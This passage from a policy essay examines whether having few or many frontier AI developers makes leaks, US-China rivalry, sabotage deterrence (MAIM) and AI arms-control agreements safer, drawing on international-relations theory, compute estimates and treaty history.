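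Keeping the methods secret is harder with more developers, since a single leak or well-meant publication can expose them. If each developer has the 16 per cent chance of misjudgement from the earlier example, the chance that at least one publishes harmful details is 29 per cent with two developers and 82 per cent with ten. For this problem, a few developers seem better than one or ten, because the second checks and supplements the first's work, while later ones add less to the search but just as much to the risk of a leak.

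The repairs depend on many organisations besides the developers. In OpenAI's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*, Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Oracle joined Anthropic and OpenAI in supporting a faster move to the new standards. Smaller organisations may take much longer. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that more than 100 companies had already warned in August that hospitals, water plants and others had only months to prepare for AI-assisted attacks.

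Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models are six to seven months behind the leaders in cybersecurity, so followers might be able to repeat the discoveries around then. Slowing only the leaders would delay the next discovery of this kind, but it would give defenders little extra time to deal with this one, because that time depends on how fast the followers advance.

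## Rival states and a small number of developers

Many of the followers are Chinese, and American law can't require them to slow down. Unlike companies, governments can also restrict exports, sign treaties, sabotage data centres and go to war. Having few developers might make conflicts between states easier to manage or more likely to start. But the number of developers can change without changing the number of countries at the frontier. If every American developer merged into one, or ten new American start-ups joined them, the leading countries would still be the United States and China.

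### Two great powers or several

In a similar debate about great powers, Kenneth Waltz argued in *The Stability of a Bipolar World* (1964) that two superpowers were safer than several. Each knows who its opponent is and can't leave threats to others. Each can also defend itself without any particular ally, so an ally can't drag it into a war. In 1956, for example, the United States restrained Britain and France after they had seized part of the Suez Canal. With more great powers, leaders have more rivals to misjudge. Five powers have ten relationships to assess, compared with only one for two powers. Waltz (2000) wrote that uncertainty about states' relative strength multiplies as their number grows.

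Deutsch and Singer (1964), in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, expected the opposite, with wars becoming rarer and less intense as the number of powers rose. One reason was that a government with four rivals can give each only a quarter of its attention on average, which makes an arms race harder to keep up than it would be against a single rival. The other was that when there are several powers, an opponent on one issue may be an ally on the next, so fewer quarrels become permanent.

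Deutsch and Singer considered a system stable if no state came to dominate it, most states survived and no large war broke out. This definition combines safety with contestability. They thought that even a world of several powers would eventually break down, but that it might give people time to build better institutions. Supporters of pacing hope that slowing AI development would also give people that time.

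In *Bipolarity and War* (1984), Wayman tested both views on wars involving the major powers between 1815 and 1965. He measured how much of the major powers' strength the top two held, and separately how far alliances had hardened into rival blocs. When the top two held less than half, three-quarters of the wars that broke out were large, including both world wars, and when they held more than half, three-quarters were small, which supports Waltz. But in the twentieth century, more war followed when alliances hardened into blocs, as Deutsch and Singer would expect, while the nineteenth century showed the reverse. The evidence comes from a small number of wars, and the result on power is weaker if the cutoffs are changed.

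Power in AI is concentrated by Wayman's measure, since the United States has most of the world's AI computing capacity. But Waltz was describing two superpowers that could deter each other. A country with seven times its rival's computing capacity may be tempted to seek dominance, and the rival has reason to fear that it will.

### What carries over from nuclear weapons

Waltz also thought that the spread of nuclear weapons could make the world safer, and debated this with the political scientist Scott Sagan in a 1995 book, *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*. According to *Waltzing to Armageddon?* in The National Interest, Waltz held that having nuclear weapons makes all states more cautious, especially weak ones. He thought that if fighting did break out, a few warheads would probably shock both sides into stopping. Sagan replied that the military organizations that control the weapons have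 accidents, follow rigid routines and sometimes favour attacking a rival before it grows stronger. He also argued that a new nuclear power might fail to build weapons that could survive a first strike.

Waltz's argument applies poorly to AI. Nuclear weapons make leaders cautious because everyone knows what a warhead does and because the victim of an attack can still retaliate. Nobody knows what a much more capable AI could do, and a country that lost the race might be unable to retaliate. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports fears that AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make missile defence almost perfect. The political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to defeat these technologies. But Rendall and his co-authors point out that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could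 make governments quicker to attack in a crisis.

Sagan's argument applies more directly, because the organizations that control frontier AI are mostly private companies that have already had accidents. During the July break-in, Hugging Face didn't know whose AI agents were attacking it. If the target had been a Chinese power company, Beijing might have suspected an American government attack. Having few developers would make the source easier to identify, since officials would have fewer companies to call.

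Governments also have trouble measuring each other's AI. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes two independent estimates of China's computing power, based on the supply of chips and the needs of China's models. Both came to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or the computing power of that many Nvidia H100 chips, but ChinaTalk was confident in the figure only to within a factor of ten. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts China's capacity at 4.6 million, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. Part of the difference may come from timing, since China keeps adding chips.

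Individual data centres are easier to measure. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* explains how Epoch AI worked out the electrical power of a large Huawei site by counting its cooling units in satellite images and calculating how much heat they could remove. Sales figures suggested which chips were using that power. But satellite images can't show which model the chips are training or how good its algorithms are.

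Leaders can therefore hold very different views of who is ahead. President Trump said in September that the United States led by at least a year and perhaps two. The Institute for Progress puts the lead at about six and a half months.

Unlike a missile, an AI model is easy to copy. This makes a permanent monopoly less likely, which should reduce the fear of losing the race. But it also gives rival states a reason to steal from each other and hide their own work, which makes misjudgement more likely.

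### Would a slowdown hand China the lead?

American opponents of pacing often argue that China would take the lead. Amodei partly agrees. In a passage quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, he writes that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead if democracies slow down by more than their lead. American developers with a lead of six and a half months would lose it in 13 months if they moved at half speed and their Chinese rivals kept their present pace. A single two-month delay would leave the Americans four and a half months ahead.

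China would find it hard to move much faster because it lacks advanced chips. In November, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had only 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site at 81,000 H100-equivalents and projects 141,000 by early 2028. China has plenty of electricity, but Xataka reports that Nvidia's newest chips do about 2.5 times as much computing with the same power, so a Chinese site would have only about 40 per cent of the computing capacity of an American site with the same power supply.

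Production figures are worse for China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, that figure could fall to about 1 per cent by 2028. Nvidia would then have about 11 times as much suitable memory and get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte, or about 99 times as much in total. According to Epoch AI, even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory, it would produce only about 11 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia.

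Chinese companies are nevertheless becoming less dependent on Nvidia. DeepSeek said in December that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling large-scale user traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to the state-run Global Times' *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*. Answering users' questions is less demanding than training a frontier model, but moving that work to Huawei chips frees scarce Nvidia ones for training. According to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek and Huawei release open-source Ascend AI programming tools*, Huawei says its chips also did part of the training of an earlier, lighter DeepSeek model and expects developers to use its systems widely for training in 2027.

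Chinese models trail American ones by little more than six months, a smaller gap than China's shortage of chips would suggest. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has 16 times as much computing power for training AI as China. A developer that quadruples its computing power every year would take two years to close a gap that size. The institute says that a major reason Chinese models are so close is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another. If so, slower progress by the leading American developers would also slow China. If Chinese developers are instead making better use of their chips, a long American slowdown would be riskier.

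Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organization GovAI, thinks Americans exaggerate China's other advantages. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it can't use the surplus for computing without chips. Some prominent researchers have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025.

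In Washington, Qian asked people who wanted a bigger lead before slowing down how big it would have to be, and nobody had a clear answer. Trump's position in September also suggests that a bigger lead might not be enough. He believed the lead was at least a year, about twice the measured one, but still said the United States wouldn't be "putting on brakes", as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports. If no lead is ever big enough, better evidence about Chinese capacity won't persuade people to accept a slowdown.

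The measures that protect the American lead may also encourage China to compete. Xataka describes American export restrictions as both slowing Chinese chipmaking and stimulating it. This partly supports the claim that concentration abroad makes rivals speed up. But China is responding to the restrictions and to American dominance, and would have the same reasons to build its own chips however many frontier developers the United States had.

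### Sabotage and pre-emptive attack

A country that can't catch up might try to stop the leader. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, calls the resulting stand-off mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other would destroy it in return. Under MAIM, if a state sees a rival trying to dominate the world through AI, it sabotages the rival's project, first by covert means or cyberattack and if necessary by bombing data centres. Because each state expects this response, none tries to dominate.

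Hendrycks and his co-authors think major powers are already in this position. They want governments to make it safer by agreeing on how a conflict would escalate, building data centres away from cities and letting rivals see enough to avoid false alarms.

Whether sabotage is worthwhile depends partly on how many projects the attacker must stop. Suppose a country would lose 100 if a rival dominated it, and the rival's AI project has a 30 per cent chance of leading to that, so the expected loss is 30. An attack with a 50 per cent chance of stopping the project reduces the expected loss by 15, which is worthwhile if the likely retaliation would cause a loss of 10. If there are three equally advanced projects, the attacker must stop all of them. If the attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance of stopping all three is 12.5 per cent, and the attack reduces the expected loss by less than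 4. Even if having three projects doubled the chance of domination, the reduction would be only 7.5, which is still less than the loss from retaliation.

A single national project would be the most tempting target for a rival state. With three companies, a rival that disabled only the leader would gain little time, since the next company is close behind. This protection is weaker if the companies share a power grid or a cloud provider.

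The main criticisms of MAIM concern whether the threat would work. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that spies could miss a dangerous project or mistake an ordinary project for a dangerous one, because visible signs such as data centres and chips may not reveal a breakthrough in algorithms. Suppose a rival has a 2 per cent chance each year of making a real attempt at dominance. If its opponents detect 90 per cent of real attempts and mistake ordinary work for an attempt in 5 per cent of other years, nearly three in four alarms will be false.

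Timing is another difficulty. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that once AI systems are rapidly improving themselves, rivals may have too little time to notice and respond. They would have to act earlier, when the danger was less clear and an attack harder to justify.

The nuclear comparison is also weak. Mutual assured destruction threatens retaliation for an attack, whereas MAIM requires a state to attack first, perhaps striking a nuclear power. The damage may not last either, because the developer can restore a copy of its model and its researchers still know how they built it. Fear of sabotage could also drive projects underground or onto military bases, where rivals would find them harder to assess.

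Governments may still try sabotage despite these weaknesses. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND analysis, models a race in which the United States and China would both grow most by cooperating but end up sabotaging each other. Repeating the game makes the outcome worse, although repetition usually helps a cartel hold together. The prospect of decisive new weapons or a pre-emptive strike makes it worse still. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds the growing risks of misuse and loss of control, which threaten both countries. A government's view of these shared risks may therefore matter more than how many developers its rival has.

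A leading country could reduce a rival's motive to attack by sharing some of the benefits of its AI. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealed AI chips with a second processor that checks how the chip is being used. The leader could install its model on such chips in the rival country. The rival would have private access that the leader couldn't revoke, but it couldn't copy the model or remove its safeguards. The chips would have to withstand tampering by a determined government, which is technically difficult.

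### Can two states agree on limits more easily than many?

Two governments need to persuade only each other, and the American and Chinese presidents made some progress in September 2026. After a three-day summit in Washington, they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, hold talks on AI in November and improve communication between their armed forces in a crisis. The channel could prevent an accident at a company from becoming a confrontation between states, without slowing any developer down.

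Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that humans would always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI wouldn't carry out major military actions on its own. The Chinese account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) is broader, saying only that Xi wanted the countries to work together to keep AI under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance. The two governments also still have to decide what counts as a major action.

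*Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump also spoke of "joint guardrails" and moderate regulation, while Bessent said the United States must stay ahead. The summits are good evidence that two leaders can quickly agree to talk about AI, but the leaders haven't yet agreed to limit its development.

The freeze that Susan Rice proposes would go much further. Only the United States and China would have to sign it, but China has reason to reject a freeze because it would preserve the American lead. The United States, in turn, has reason to reject a shared ceiling on capability, which would let China catch up.

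Naval powers had a similar problem in 1922. The Washington Naval Treaty limited the battleships of five countries and allowed Japan three tons for every five allowed to Britain and to the United States. Japan resented the ratio and gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) includes the treaty in a study of how such agreements end.

| Agreement | Parties | What happened |
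|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 2 | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| New START, on nuclear arms | 2 | Russia suspended its participation before the treaty expired |
| Washington Naval Treaty | 5 | Several members broke its rules or its spirit, and Japan gave notice |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 190 | North Korea withdrew; India, Pakistan and Israel never joined |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 189 | No member withdrew, but Russia's president admitted a violation |
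| Paris Agreement, on climate | 194 | The United States withdrew twice, and most members missed a reporting deadline in 2025 |

The small agreements were no more durable than the large ones. A two-member agreement ends when either member leaves, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty survived North Korea's departure. But the small agreements restricted the most powerful weapons of the most powerful states, while most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty only promised not to acquire weapons they had never had. Six examples chosen for their resemblance to AI can't show how often either kind of agreement fails, but they do suggest that a small membership makes demanding limits easier to negotiate and doesn't protect those limits when a member's interests change.

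Finke also found that none of the treaties in the study set a test for when its purpose had been fulfilled and its restrictions could end. Rice's freeze would need such a test. Finke thinks the most relevant one is whether safety research has made enough progress, but that is harder to verify than a fixed date and has little precedent.

Finke therefore proposes a five-year limit on the computing power used to train a model. During that time, a new organization would work out conditions for relaxing the limit. If the members couldn't agree on them, they could extend the limit by two years or end it. A member could leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took to construct. Progress would continue under the limit, since better data and algorithms also improve models.

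Any such agreement would need inspections, which would be easier with only a few large owners of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Petrie and colleagues propose sealed chips that could prove a training run stayed below a limit without revealing the model. These couldn't account for ordinary chips that a government had hidden beforehand. Epoch AI's estimates of how many chips had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025 range from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents.

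The historian Niall Ferguson thinks the two governments should start negotiating soon. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), he compares the present to the years around the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, after which the United States and the Soviet Union began to limit nuclear tests and arsenals. He expects an agreement between the two governments to ease the race between American companies as well. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war before they accepted limits.

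### Countries without a frontier developer

Nearly four in five people live outside the United States and China. They share the danger of a catastrophe but would have no say in an agreement between the two. Their countries have received only about 18 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022, and American companies own much of the capacity outside the United States. A slowdown might benefit these countries by lowering the risk of catastrophe and giving them time to adapt, but it would make them more dependent if it also entrenched a few foreign suppliers.

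The June order that cut off foreign nationals from Anthropic's best models showed the risk of that dependence. A foreign hospital or ministry that relied on those models could have lost them through a decision its own government had no part in. Having three American suppliers instead of one wouldn't help if Washington restricted them all.

Access to both American and Chinese models gives such countries more bargaining power. Open-weight models give them more independence, but an agreement between the superpowers might end the release of the strongest ones, which are mostly Chinese. A joint project among allies would give its members some influence but would not help countries outside the alliance.

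Excluded countries can also regulate the models that companies sell to them. Ferguson doubts that European rules will have much effect, because Europe has only one real AI company, France's Mistral. But a government doesn't need a domestic developer to set conditions for access to its market. Threatening to deny access works best when the market is large and the country can manage without the product, so dependence on a few suppliers weakens the threat.

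The United States and China also have a reason to include these countries. If the two stopped development for longer than their lead over other countries, a developer elsewhere could reach the frontier. Finke considers this a likely reason for members to leave an agreement, and expects them to press other countries to join. Those countries could ask for something in return, such as guaranteed access to models or a role in inspections.

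The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security was an attempt to involve more countries. Six of them, including France and Canada, signed it on 9 November, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026), the signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign.

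The alerts could be valuable to a country with no developer of its own, because it would otherwise depend on Washington, Beijing or the press for news of an accident. They would cover two of the three companies with the strongest public models. The promise of testing is worth less, because a company can keep it and still refuse any test it decides isn't appropriate.
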